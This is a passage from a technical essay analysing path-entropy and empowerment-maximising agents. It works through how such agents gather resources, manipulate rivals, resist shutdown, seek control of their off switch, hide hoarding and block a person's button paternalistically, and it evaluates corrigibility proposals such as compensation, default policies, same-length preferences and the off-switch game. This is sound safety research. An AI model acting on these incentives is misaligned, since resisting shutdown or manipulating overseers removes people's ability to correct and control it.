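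The simulated four-legged robot behaved similarly when it needed food. It started with 200 units of energy, could store up to 400, and gained 25 whenever it came close enough to the food. The MOP robot walked straight to the food, then made random excursions away from it.

### Luring the cat

In another of their experiments, the agent was a mouse that had to reach food while avoiding a cat. The mouse had a small home that the cat couldn't enter, but the only food was in the far corner of a larger arena with an obstacle in the middle. The cat moved at random, with a bias toward the mouse. One visit to the food filled the mouse's store, which held 15 units in the standard version.

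The mouse often approached the cat and then ran around the obstacle. The cat followed, which left the food unguarded. When the mouse had plenty of energy, it kept away from the cat, but when it was close to starving, it risked being caught.

The MOP mouse circled clockwise and counterclockwise about equally often, whereas a mouse rewarded only for survival went clockwise up to 90% of the time. To keep the MOP mouse from the food, someone would therefore have to block both routes.

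The mouse never took more food than it needed, but it got that food by manipulating the cat, even though its objective didn't include anything about the cat. An agent that needs few resources may still use harmful methods to get them. If people controlled an AI system's electricity, how the system kept its supply could matter more than how much it used.

### Uncertain supplies

We might expect an agent that can't count on finding food to guard what it has. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote tested MOP with an uncertain food supply, in a five-by-five grid with food sites in two opposite corners. At each step, food had a 20% chance of appearing at an empty site and a 20% chance of disappearing from a full one. The agent could tell whether a site had food only by standing on it. Its store held 30 units, and a successful visit added 15.

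They compared the MOP agent with an active inference agent, which had a setting that controlled how strictly it followed its best plan. The table uses the value of that setting at which the two agents had similar lifespans and chose actions about equally randomly.

| Behavior | MOP agent | Active inference agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trips between the two sites per thousand steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
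| Time spent on a food site | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from the nearest site | 42% | 22% |

The MOP agent wandered until its energy fell to about 15 units, half of what it could store, and then headed for food. Crossing the grid takes at least eight steps, so the agent kept some reserve but not a large one.

At its strictest setting, the active inference agent spent 99.8% of its time at a single site and lived for about 4,900 steps on average, much longer than at the setting in the table. The MOP agent therefore gave up a good deal of potential lifespan to roam.

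### Building a bridge

The agents in these experiments could eat but couldn't change their surroundings. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) let agents do so in a world of blocks resembling Minecraft. An agent could move, pick up a block, put it down or destroy it. It estimated its empowerment by trying 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions in its model of the world and counting the different places where they ended. It then took the action that led to the highest estimate.

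In one test, a stream of lava separated the agent from most of its world, and touching the lava was fatal. Within 50 turns, the agent usually picked up a block, placed it over the lava and crossed. It had no goal of reaching the other side, but holding a block gave it more options, and so did placing the block over the lava.

In a harder test, the lava spread. No agent died in about 50 trials. Some dug tunnels and sealed the entrance, and others stopped the lava with dams and trenches. The most common solution was a small island, sometimes a single block on which the agent then did nothing.

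Salge and colleagues showed that an agent can use materials to gain access and safety without being told to. But their agents maximized empowerment rather than path entropy, and had an exact model of their world.

### Stores with a limit

None of these experiments tests hoarding. The MOP agents could store at most 100, 20, 400 and 30 units of energy, and a full agent gained nothing by eating more. The block-world agents needed no energy and could carry only one block. In the four-room world, food also never ran out, so even an agent with unlimited storage would have had little reason to build a large reserve.

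A small calculation suggests what would happen without the limit. An agent with almost no stored food reaches a supply that will vanish as soon as the agent leaves. Each step of eating adds a net nine units to its store but allows only one action. Each step after leaving uses one unit and offers a choice of equally good actions. The agent counts only action entropy, and it dies when its stored food runs out.

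With γ = 0.99, the best plan is to eat for 25 steps and leave with about 225 units, more than twice what the four-room agent could store. With γ = 0.999, the best plan is to eat for about 256 steps and leave with 2,300 units. The agent eventually stops eating because it discounts the distant future, and eating longer would delay the choices it is saving up for. But the amount it stores grows roughly in proportion to how far ahead it looks, so a very far-sighted agent would want a very large store.

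### More options or more safety

Besides postponing starvation, resources can give an agent new things to do or protect it from accidents, rivals and people who might switch it off. New options and protection have very different effects on path entropy.

To compare them, take an agent that has k equally good actions at every step and counts only action entropy. At each step there is a probability δ that something shuts it down permanently. The value of being on is then

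V = ln k / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

Value grows with the logarithm of the number of options. Going from four options to eight adds as much value as going from four million to eight million, so each additional option adds less than the one before. Reducing the risk makes the denominator smaller, which increases the whole value proportionally.

With k = 4 options, γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk per step, being on is worth 69.7 nats. Removing the risk raises this to 138.6 nats, while keeping the risk but increasing the options to 16 raises it to 139.3. Removing the risk is therefore worth about as much to this agent as quadrupling its options.

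The next table shows how many options an agent facing the 1% risk would need to be as well off as it would be without the risk.

| Discount factor | Starting with 4 options | Starting with 100 options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| γ = 0.9 | 4.5 | 151 |
| γ = 0.99 | 16 | 9,550 |
| γ = 0.999 | 4.1 million | about 10²² |

An agent that looks further ahead values safety far more relative to variety. Wealth has the same effect, because an agent that already has many options loses more when it is shut down. A far-sighted agent would therefore use most of its resources for protection once it had a reasonable range of things to do. The calculation is the same whether the danger is a hardware fault or a person with an off switch, so "protection" can mean weakening people's control.

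Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that causal entropy could provide a physical definition of wealth. Under such a definition, money would count as wealth only if it opened new possibilities for an agent or protected existing ones.

### Where the appetite ends

How much protection an agent gathers depends on how much each additional unit reduces the risk. Suppose the agent with four options again faces a 1% risk, and gathering one unit of protection takes one step, during which it has no choice of action. It gathers units until the next one isn't worth the lost step. The table compares two ways the units might reduce the risk.

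| Effect of protection | Units gathered at γ = 0.99 | Units gathered at γ = 0.999 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each unit halves the remaining risk | 6 | 13 |
| n units divide the original risk by n + 1 | 8 | 89 |

A far-sighted agent keeps gathering resources for much longer when they protect it poorly than when they protect it well, because good protection soon makes it safe enough to stop. The worrying dangers are therefore those the agent can reduce only a little at a time, such as the chance that somebody somewhere will decide to switch it off.

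The agent stops gathering resources in these examples only because the act of gathering lowers its value. If other programs gathered resources for it in the background, each additional unit would still raise its value slightly, so it would always prefer more.

However, the value an agent can gain from resources is limited. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that when action and state entropy have equal weight, no state can be worth more than ln(actions × states)/(1 − γ), where "actions" is the largest number available in any state. In the example with γ = 0.99, the value can't exceed 138.6 nats. After ten units that each halve the risk, an eleventh adds only 0.07 nats, and the agent is 7% more likely to take it than to take any other action. The desire for more never quite disappears, but it can become too weak to have much effect, though a new kind of danger would strengthen it again.

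People's reactions could change the result in either direction. An agent that expects people to switch it off for hoarding has a reason to take less, but also to hide what it takes.

### Whether other agents lose

Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that agents driven by causal entropic forces are "competing to consume future histories", much as living things compete for material resources. But in their only simulation of two agents with this drive, the agents ended up cooperating.

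In this string-pulling puzzle, the two discs were in separate compartments, and each had its own entropic force. Each also had a handle at one end of a string that held an object neither disc could reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and friction so that pulling together moved the object much more strongly than pulling alone or at different times. They also placed the discs unevenly, so that bad timing would pull the string out of one disc's reach. The discs lined up, pushed down on their handles together and brought the object to their compartments, where both could knock it around.

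The discs cooperated without being programmed to, but the puzzle made cooperation the best choice for each of them. Neither could get the object alone, and the walls kept either from driving the other away. The formula may also have favored cooperation, because it counts the paths of the whole system. If the simulation counted both discs' paths, a disc would have lowered its own path entropy by immobilizing the other. An MOP agent that counts only its own actions has no such reason to leave others free, though one that also counts state entropy may, as in an experiment with a pet behind a fence.

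Studies of other agents with related objectives suggest that the outcome depends on the situation. *Empowerment* describes some cases where one agent can gain empowerment only at another's expense, some where selfish agents all end up with high empowerment, and some where they settle into something like a stalemate. In *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour* (2017), agents that each try to preserve their own future paths avoid the regions where their paths would overlap. They give up little by keeping apart when there is enough room.

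Agents can also interfere with each other without competing for anything scarce. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) treats the actions of other agents as noise that reduces each agent's influence over its own future. An empowerment-seeking agent would therefore benefit if the others kept away or became more predictable. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an agent's empowerment can stay high if the others behave submissively. It also suggests that agents may tacitly agree to each keep to their own "toy", but that they may also have to defend places where they have a lot of control.

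The block world adds another source of conflict. Salge and colleagues found that agents able to climb built staircases, while flying agents destroyed blocks, which only got in their way. Each kind was usually worse off in a world rebuilt by the other than in one it had rebuilt for itself, whereas a second climbing agent could have used the first one's staircase at once. By analogy, an AI system that rearranged its surroundings to suit itself could harm people without deliberately taking anything from them, because its needs differ from theirs.

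### When to expect conflict

The formula for the value of being on also implies that an MOP agent has less reason to risk a fight for more options when it already has many. Suppose it could double its options by seizing a rival's, failure would destroy it, and it faces no other danger. With four options, it gains from trying only if the chance of failure is below 33%. The limit falls to 13% with 100 options and to 7% with 10,000.

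The calculation changes if the rival can shut the agent down. When the rival poses a 1% risk of shutdown at every step, an agent with γ = 0.99 gains from trying to eliminate it even if the attempt has a 49% chance of failing. This holds however many options the agent has. An agent with γ = 0.9 gains only if the chance of failure is at most 8%.

Cooperation is therefore most likely when agents have more options together than either would alone, and when neither can shut the other out afterward. They can also coexist if there is plenty of room and neither threatens the other. Conflict is likely when one agent can gain only at another's expense and can do so safely, and most likely when one can end all of the other's future paths.

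*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* describes a group that maximizes its combined path entropy by spreading its members evenly over the available paths. If two agents share 16 options, an equal split gives them a combined action entropy of 4.2 nats per step, while a split of 15 and 1 gives only 2.7. Entropy grows with the logarithm of the number of options, so maximizing the group's total favors sharing, but an agent maximizing only its own entropy would still prefer 15 options to 8.

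The people who operate an AI system can switch it off, but they may also supply its electricity and repair its hardware. An entropy-seeking system that depended on them would have a strong reason to keep them around and able to work. It would have much less reason to do so once it could get power and repairs without them, and their ability to switch it off would still be a threat.

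## Making the agent neutral about being switched off

For an agent that maximizes path entropy, a person with an off switch is a danger, much like a hardware fault. Designers could try to remove the agent's motive for resisting shutdown by changing its objective so that it is indifferent to being on or off. They could attempt this in at least four ways, but indifference alone would not make the agent corrigible.

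### What corrigibility requires

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, describe a corrigible agent as one that does at least the following:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as an off switch when they break, or at least reports the damage.
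- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

They then studied a simpler problem, in which the only correction is a shutdown button, and listed five conditions for the agent's objective. The objective should give the agent a reason to shut down when someone presses the button, no reason to prevent a press, and no reason to cause one. It should favor building other agents only if those agents also obey the button. Otherwise, it should lead the agent to pursue its normal goal, which here is maximizing path entropy.

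Soares and colleagues knew of no objective that meets all five conditions. They recommended building an agent that has no motive to deceive people or block the button, rather than simply adding penalties for those actions, because a penalized agent would still search for harmful actions that the penalties didn't cover. They compared adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element.

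### Paying the agent for what it loses

The most direct change is to give the agent a reward on shutdown equal to the value it loses by being shut down. For the usual agent, with four actions per step and γ = 0.9, that reward is 13.9 nats, the full value of being on. Complying and resisting then have equal value. If one action complies and one resists, the agent complies half the time, compared with once in 262,145 times without the reward.

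Half the time isn't good enough. To get 99% compliance, designers would have to add a reward of ln 99 = 4.6 nats for shutting down after a press, and the agent might then want someone to press the button. The formula that Soares and colleagues examine deals with this by adjusting the payment:

f = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed]

Here U_N is the normal goal, U_S is the reward for shutting down properly, and the agent receives f on top of U_S if someone presses the button. The first term removes the reason to prevent a press, and the second removes the reason to cause one. They proved that an agent with this objective shuts down when it sees a press, and that it won't give up any of its normal goal just to change the chance of a press.

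Path entropy adds a complication, because the payment covers the outcome but not the choice. If people decide whether to switch the agent off, the agent's situation is worth 12.5 nats either way (the 13.9 nats, discounted by one step). If the agent decides, it has two equally good actions, and its situation is worth

ln(e^12.5 + e^12.5) = 12.5 + ln 2 = 13.2 nats

Controlling this decision therefore gives the agent an extra ln 2 = 0.69 nats. If the agent has one earlier chance to take control of the decision from people, with one action for taking control and one for leaving it with them, it takes control 65% of the time.

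Compensation makes the agent neutral about being off, but the agent still has an incentive to control the switch, and this incentive is stronger if it would keep control from then on. With full compensation, switching off is as good as any of the four ordinary actions, so controlling the switch would give the agent five good actions at every step instead of four. It then takes control 88% of the time at γ = 0.9, and all but about one time in four billion at γ = 0.99.

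Designers could subtract 0.69 nats from the agent's score when it has the choice, but they would have to identify every situation that gives it some control over the switch. Counting state entropy as well as action entropy doesn't reliably help. With equal weights, a decision by people that the agent considers a coin toss also adds 0.69 nats, but a press it considers 1% likely adds only 0.06, so the agent would gain by making people less predictable.

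The payment also has to be updated as the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent might start out indifferent and then win the lottery, which would give it a reason to stay on. Similarly, if our agent finds a way to get eight actions per step while the payment stays at 13.9 nats, it complies only once in 513 times.

Even if the compensation always keeps up with the agent's losses, two problems remain, both of which Soares and colleagues proved for their formula. The agent has no reason to make the things it builds obey the button. Suppose it writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It won't accept any inconvenience to make the machinery stop safely when someone presses the button, however badly U_S rates the result. Because the compensation covers whatever the agent loses under U_S, the agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button.

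The agent may also "manage the news". In one example, an agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it would average 5 points by just watching the coin. Instead, it builds a small arm that presses the button after tails. The button now stays unpressed only after heads, which raises the average result without a press to 10. The points the agent receives for a press depend on that average, so they also rise to 10, and the agent expects 10 points however the coin lands.

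A reward based on what the agent would actually have received after tails would avoid this. Soares and colleagues suggest that this kind of counterfactual reasoning might help, but they think the problem with the machinery is harder to fix.

### Scoring the agent against a default

Another approach is to stop rewarding variety as such, and instead score the agent by how closely it follows a default policy π₀. The usual measure is relative entropy:

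D = Σ π(a|s) ln [ π(a|s) / π₀(a|s) ]

D is zero if the agent chooses actions with the same probabilities as the default, and positive otherwise. The agent receives −D at each step, so it can never score above zero. If the default chooses evenly among n available actions, −D equals the action entropy minus ln n. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that subtracting ln n removes the preference for states with more actions.

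With no other reward and no weight on state entropy, the best policy is to copy the default everywhere. Every state, including death, is then worth zero. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested such an agent in their grid world, and it died very quickly. They wanted the opposite from a theory of behavior. For shutdown, though, this is an advantage, because the agent complies with shutdown requests exactly as often as the default does, however far ahead it looks.

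This works only if the default changes when the agent is off. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that a default with the same set of actions everywhere, even after death, gives an objective equivalent to MOP. If the default has nine actions, an agent that is off can only "stay", so it scores −ln 9 ≈ −2.2 nats at every step. An agent that remains on can score zero, so the full survival drive returns.

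An agent with no other reward won't look for food or do any work unless its default already does. Designers could add a reward for useful work, but this also rewards staying on. Suppose the agent earns one point per step while it is on, a point counts as much as one nat of divergence from the default, and γ = 0.9. A default that complies with shutdown 99% of the time then produces an agent that complies 1.2% of the time. If closeness to the default counts ten times as much, compliance rises to 97.6%, but the agent also departs less from the default when doing so would help it work well.

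If the default never resists shutdown, no reward would make the agent resist, because the penalty for an action to which the default gives zero probability is infinite. But the default would have to exclude every action that weakens people's control, including those its designers hadn't thought of.

### Comparing only futures of equal length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences between two futures only if shutdown comes after the same number of steps in both. The agent picks at random between futures of different lengths, however much either one is improved. If it were merely indifferent between them, any small improvement to one would make it prefer that one. Similarly, a person may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after the seller adds chocolate chips to the mint.

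A choice about shutdown usually changes how likely each length is, without making any length certain. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it:

| Action | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if it comes one step later | Chance of the later shutdown | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
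| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the actions separately for each length. Allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip in both cases, so the agent allows it. The proof also assumes that an agent with no preference between some outcomes won't give anything up to change their odds, just as a customer with no favorite flavor won't bribe the ice cream seller to rig a prize wheel.

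When one action is better at some lengths and worse at others, the agent adds up the utilities for all lengths and ignores how its action affects the probability of each length. It behaves as if it couldn't affect when it is shut down, although it may know that it can.

Like the power-seeking theorems, Thornley's don't cover MOP directly, because path entropy depends on the agent's own policy. But we can copy the construction by maximizing

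J = Σ w_T H_T, over T = 1, 2, 3, …

Here H_T is the entropy of the agent's choices over T steps, calculated as if shutdown came after exactly T steps whatever the agent did. The weights w_T are fixed in advance. Resisting shutdown may make a long future more likely, but it can't increase that future's weight, so the agent gains nothing by resisting. If resisting also uses up steps in which the agent could have made choices, it lowers H_T for most values of T.

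Suppose the weights fall by 10% with each step, so that later steps count as much as they do for an MOP agent with γ = 0.9. The agent has one action for complying, which almost certainly leads to shutdown, and one for resisting. Otherwise it has four actions per step. The table gives the chance of compliance.

| Cost of resisting | MOP agent | Same-length agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 262,145 | 50% |
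| One step without choices | 1 in 75,000 | 78% |
| Ten steps without choices | 1.3% | 99.97% |

The improvement is very large but falls short of what Thornley wants. An agent with Thornley's preferences never takes an action if it prefers another, so it would comply every time in the last two rows. An entropy-seeking agent gives every action some probability, and a small penalty makes an action only slightly less likely. To get compliance every time, designers would have to stop rewarding variety in any choice that affects the switch.

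The same-length agent may still gather power while it runs, because more options raise the entropy for nearly every shutdown time. When it has one chance to double its actions from four to eight instead of taking one of its four ordinary actions, it does so 99% of the time, exactly as the MOP agent would. The objective does not discourage it from taking options that belong to someone else.

An agent that is neutral about being switched off still has reason to protect itself from accidents. In Thornley's proposal, shutdown can be defined as receiving a specific signal, so a robot would still wait for a gap in the traffic before crossing a road. But under that definition, cutting the power without sending the signal counts as damage rather than shutdown, so the agent has a reason to guard its power supply against people who might do this.

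Thornley accepts that such agents can be reckless. In another example, an agent can earn $1 honestly, with a 1% chance of shutdown at the next step, or steal $2, with a 99% chance. If it keeps running, it earns another $100 either way. The agent steals, because stealing earns $1 more whether or not it is shut down at the next step. Thornley replies that people can at least shut the agent down and retrain it. This is reasonable for small thefts, but not for harm that people can't undo.

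One objection is that an agent may be able to manipulate people without setting back its goal. A very persuasive system might have two ways of finishing a sentence that serve its goal equally well, one of which leaves the user more reluctant to press the button. Over thousands of sentences, this could add up to effective control. Thornley replies that people can usually arrange for resisting shutdown to set back the agent's goal at least slightly. If it doesn't, the agent has no preference and picks at random, so it won't reliably choose to delay shutdown.

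This reply is only partly reassuring for an entropy-seeking agent, because picking evenly among actions can still make some effects more likely than others. If nine of ten equally good wordings make the user more reluctant to switch it off and one makes the user less so, the agent will usually increase the user's reluctance without trying to.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested training such preferences by reducing the reward for repeatedly choosing futures of the same length. In small grid worlds, their agents collected coins and could press a button to delay shutdown. The researchers measured neutrality by the entropy of the lengths an agent chose, so they were in effect rewarding one kind of path variety. They measured usefulness by comparing the coins an agent collected with the most it could have collected in a future of that length. On unfamiliar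 grids, the trained agents were 11% or 17% more useful by this measure than ordinary agents, depending on the learning algorithm. The researchers also fine-tuned language models, and reran those experiments after finding that the order of the options had partly caused the first results.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this measure hides a large loss of performance. Suppose a future lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, and the agent can collect more coins in five. An ordinary agent presses the button, while a neutral one presses it only half the time but still scores perfectly on usefulness. The loss grows without limit as more coins become available. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off keeping their tax money whether or not they go to jail, but forgets that not paying makes jail more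 likely.

Thornley answers a similar case, in which a shady character asks a driver for $10 to protect a parked car. Whether the windshield ends up intact or smashed, the driver would rather not have paid, but paying makes damage much less likely. Refusing to pay is a mistake only because the driver prefers paying and having an intact windshield to keeping the money and having a smashed one. The neutral agent has no such preference between a longer life and a shorter one. This argument defends the agent's rationality, but the agent still loses the coins. The loss hardly matters for a pure path-entropy agent, which gives up only variety that was of no use to anyone, but it does matter once the agent has work to do.

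### Minimizing path entropy

Minimizing path entropy might make an agent welcome shutdown, if maximizing it makes the agent resist. But if the agent minimizes only action entropy, shutdown makes little difference to its score, because following a fixed routine produces zero action entropy, just as being off does.

The agent prefers shutdown once state entropy is also counted. Suppose its surroundings again vary among nine equally likely states, which gives a discounted total of 22.0 nats at γ = 0.9 if the agent runs forever. If its model includes no entropy after shutdown, being off scores zero, and the agent switches itself off as soon as it can.

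In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) deliberately propose something similar, AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that such systems would avoid some of the dangers of instrumental convergence and would act as trip wires that reveal dangerous capabilities. The main worry is that a system unable to press its own shutdown button would manipulate people into pressing it. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent might deliberately cause harm to get people to do so. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this problem, but an agent that minimizes path entropy has a further problem, because shutdown isn't its actual goal.

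If the model also includes what happens after shutdown, an agent that minimizes path entropy does better to stay on and hold its surroundings still. Switching off would leave them varying, for a total of 22.0 nats. If the agent needs ten steps to still them, the total is 14.3 nats, so it will refuse to shut down until it has finished. It also has a reason to immobilize people, because they are among the least predictable things around it. An agent that maximizes path entropy has no such general reason to stop things from moving.

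The next table compares the four changes with the five conditions for a shutdown button, assuming the agent's only reward is the modified objective.

| Condition | Compensation | Closeness to a default | Same-length comparison | Minimizing path entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shuts down after a press | Half the time, unless a further reward favors it | As often as the default does | Usually, if resisting costs later choices | Only if this makes the future more predictable |
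| No reason to prevent a press | Fails, because the agent wants to hold the switch | Met | Met | Fails if the surroundings would go on varying |
| No reason to cause a press | Fails for the same reason | Met | Met | Fails if shutdown ends all variation |
| Builds only agents that obey | Not met | Only if the default does | Not met, though exact copies would share its neutrality | Not met |
| Otherwise maximizes path entropy | Met | Not met | Met, apart from ignoring its effect on its own lifespan | Not met |

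None of the changes gives the agent a reason to be honest with people or to repair a broken switch.

### The off-switch game

An agent could have a better reason to accept shutdown if people knew something it needed to know. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the person, U. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

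Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the robot waits, a person who knows the value of U will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 6. The robot gains 4 by leaving its off switch in working order. In general, the gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two choices, is

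Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] Pr(U < 0) }

The first quantity in the brackets is the expected benefit of the good actions the person would allow, and the second is the expected harm the person would prevent. The gain is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being harmful.

The result depends on the person's judgment. In the example, the whole gain disappears if the person makes the wrong decision 40% of the time. If the robot is certain that the action is good, even a tiny chance that the person will make a mistake is a reason to bypass them. This is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But the same reasoning makes the robot less willing to defer as it grows more confident, even if its confidence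 is unjustified.

Soares and colleagues raise the related problem that uncertainty about details doesn't help when the designers have described the goal wrongly. An agent built to maximize people's internal satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and be willing to find out, but it would still resist people who tried to stop it from drugging them.

A person has nothing to correct in a pure entropy objective, because the goal is a formula that the agent knows exactly and that doesn't include people's wishes. If the person's decision to press the switch has nothing to do with U, the agent learns nothing about U from the press, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that waiting for that decision is then never better than the best of the agent's other choices.

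It would make no difference if the person knew the agent's future perfectly and wanted to maximize its path entropy. Being off is worth zero to an MOP agent and no state is worth less, so U can't be negative, and no fact the person could reveal would make permanent shutdown an improvement. The second quantity in the formula is therefore zero, and so is Δ.

This also limits an argument that Thorstad makes for optimism about shutdown. Thorstad's dog prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it alone, but drops it when told to. An AI could similarly prefer to stay on until someone asks it to stop, because an urgent request would be evidence that carrying on risks a catastrophe, and because an agent that cares about people's preferences would dislike ignoring them. Both reasons are plausible for an agent that cares about people, but an MOP agent doesn't, and a catastrophe matters to it only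 if it reduces its own later choices.

Such an agent might still obey a press if it took the press as a warning of danger. Suppose someone tells it to stop for one step, and it takes this as evidence that continuing carries a 50% chance of destruction, while stopping is safe. At γ = 0.9, the usual agent with four actions stops 99% of the time if it has one action for stopping and one for continuing. It stops because the person knows something about its future options. The agent could learn from a press that it was doing something wrong only if its objective included something that matters to people.

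## Counting people's paths instead of the agent's own

For an agent that maximizes its own path entropy, permanent shutdown is the worst possible outcome. Designers could instead have the agent maximize people's path entropy, so that it tries to keep many paths open for them. Shutdown would then not directly lower the agent's score, and a working off switch would add to people's options. Researchers have built several agents like this, and they help people in simple tests. But such an agent accepts shutdown only if, by its own estimate, people would have at least as many options without it.

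### A pet behind a fence

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested something close to this with MOP. An agent shares a small grid with a pet and can use a lever in one corner to open or close a fence that divides the grid in two. The closed fence confines the pet to one side but doesn't block the agent. The agent's model includes the pet's position, so the pet's movements count toward state entropy.

When state entropy had no weight (β = 0), the agent used the lever only for variety, so the fence was open about half the time and the pet mostly stayed on the side where it started. As β increased, the agent left the fence open for longer, and with equal weights (α = β = 1) it almost always did so. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, because the agent gives up some of its own choice to give the pet more freedom.

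The agent gives up little entropy by never using the lever. If the corner offers four moves plus the lever, the loss is at most ln 5 − ln 4 ≈ 0.22 nats per visit.

The pet also moves at random, which makes it a poor model of a person. A pet that picks evenly among nine moves adds 2.2 nats per step. A pet that is heading for its basket and makes the expected move 90% of the time adds only about 0.5 nats. The agent would therefore value the pet's freedom less if the pet had a purpose that the agent understood.

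### When both the agent and people count

The fence experiment didn't include shutdown, but a small calculation can. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to its own choices and to people's, and everyone picks evenly among the available options. The agent has k actions per step while it is on. People have m′ options per step while it runs and m after it shuts down for good. Running yields ln k + ln m′ nats per step, and being off yields ln m. If the agent has one action for complying and one for resisting, the odds that it complies are

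(m / (k m′))^(γ/(1−γ)) to 1

It is more likely to comply than to resist only if m is greater than k times m′.

An agent with four actions would therefore have to take away more than three quarters of people's options before it accepted shutdown. If people have ten options without the agent and three with it, the agent resists shutdown 84% of the time at γ = 0.9. If it leaves them with two, it resists 12% of the time. The threshold rises with the number of actions available to the agent, so one with 100 actions would usually resist even while depriving people of 98% of their options.

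Small losses per person become large when they affect many people, because the options of independent people multiply. If the agent costs each of 100 people 2% of their options, their combined options fall by a factor of 7.5, and the four-action agent accepts shutdown. A 2% gain for each person would make it resist shutdown more strongly.

### When only people count

The factor k disappears if the agent's own choices don't count. The agent then has no reason to stay on when it is useless, and it will switch itself off if it finds it is reducing people's options. This is an improvement over MOP, but a difficulty arises when the agent believes it is helping.

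Suppose a person has ten options, one of which is to switch the agent off. Blocking the button for one step lowers the person's path entropy by ln 10 − ln 9 = 0.11 nats. If the agent expects to raise the person's options from 10 to 11 for the next twenty steps, staying on adds 20 × ln(11/10) = 1.9 nats, ignoring discounting. The agent therefore blocks the button, and would do so even if it gave itself only a 6% chance of being that helpful.

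Permanently disabling the button is a closer decision, because the person then loses an option at every step. Suppose the person has nine options when the agent is off, the agent's help adds a tenth, and a working button adds an eleventh. The person chooses among them with equal probability, so presses a working button one time in eleven. At γ = 0.9, leaving the button working gives the person slightly more path entropy than disabling it (23.08 nats against 23.03). At γ = 0.99, disabling it gives more (230 nats against 222). A far-sighted agent would therefore disable the button to preserve the help it expects to give.

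If the agent counted options whether or not people used them, it would score highest when the button worked but nobody pressed it, an outcome worth 240 nats at γ = 0.99. It would have a reason to leave the button alone and talk people out of using it.

This is paternalism, since the agent overrides a person's decision for the sake of that person's future options. To defer to the person, the agent would have to treat a button press as an instruction, but it treats pressing the button as just one of the things the person can do.

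### Assistants that maximize a person's options

Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics tell a robot to protect people from harm, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, argue that robots can't reliably apply such rules because words like "harm" are ambiguous even to lawyers. They propose that a robot instead maintain three things, which correspond to the three laws: the person's empowerment (protection), the person's influence over the robot (obedience) and the robot's own empowerment (self-preservation). They treat these goals as secondary to the robot's main task and don't claim that they form a complete ethics.

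Salge and Polani call the usual "kill switch" drastic and crude. Stopping a robot can hurt someone if the robot is performing a vital function or has to act to prevent an accident. That is a good argument for a safe shutdown procedure, but a weak one for letting the robot decide whether to shut down. Under their measure of obedience, the robot would have a reason to keep the switch working, because a working switch gives the person more influence over the robot. It would also have a reason to discourage the switch's use, because the person can no longer influence what the robot does once it is off.

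*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) tested assistants that try to increase a person's empowerment without knowing the person's goal. In a grid world, an assistant could move heavy blocks that trapped a simulated person. The paper compared this assistant with others that tried to infer the goal. The results below cover 100 trials with four blocks surrounding the person in the center.

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
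| --- | --- | --- |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every space on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximizes the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The goal-inferring assistants failed when they put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further clues. The empowerment assistant was slower but never got stuck this way.

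Du and colleagues also had 20 people play *Lunar Lander*, a difficult game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing site. A software copilot that didn't know the site could override the player's controls. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one that also received a small bonus for empowerment. The bonus used an easily computed substitute for empowerment, the spread of the lander's final positions over ten random simulated flights. Players said the second copilot made parts of the task easier, but their sense of control didn't improve significantly after correction for the number of questions asked.

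When the bonus had too much weight, the copilot took over and hovered. This kept the lander easy to control but prevented it from landing, which was the goal of the flight. Neither experiment had an off switch, but a copilot that prevents landing to preserve the player's options would have the same reason to prevent a permanent shutdown.

### Helping one person at another's expense

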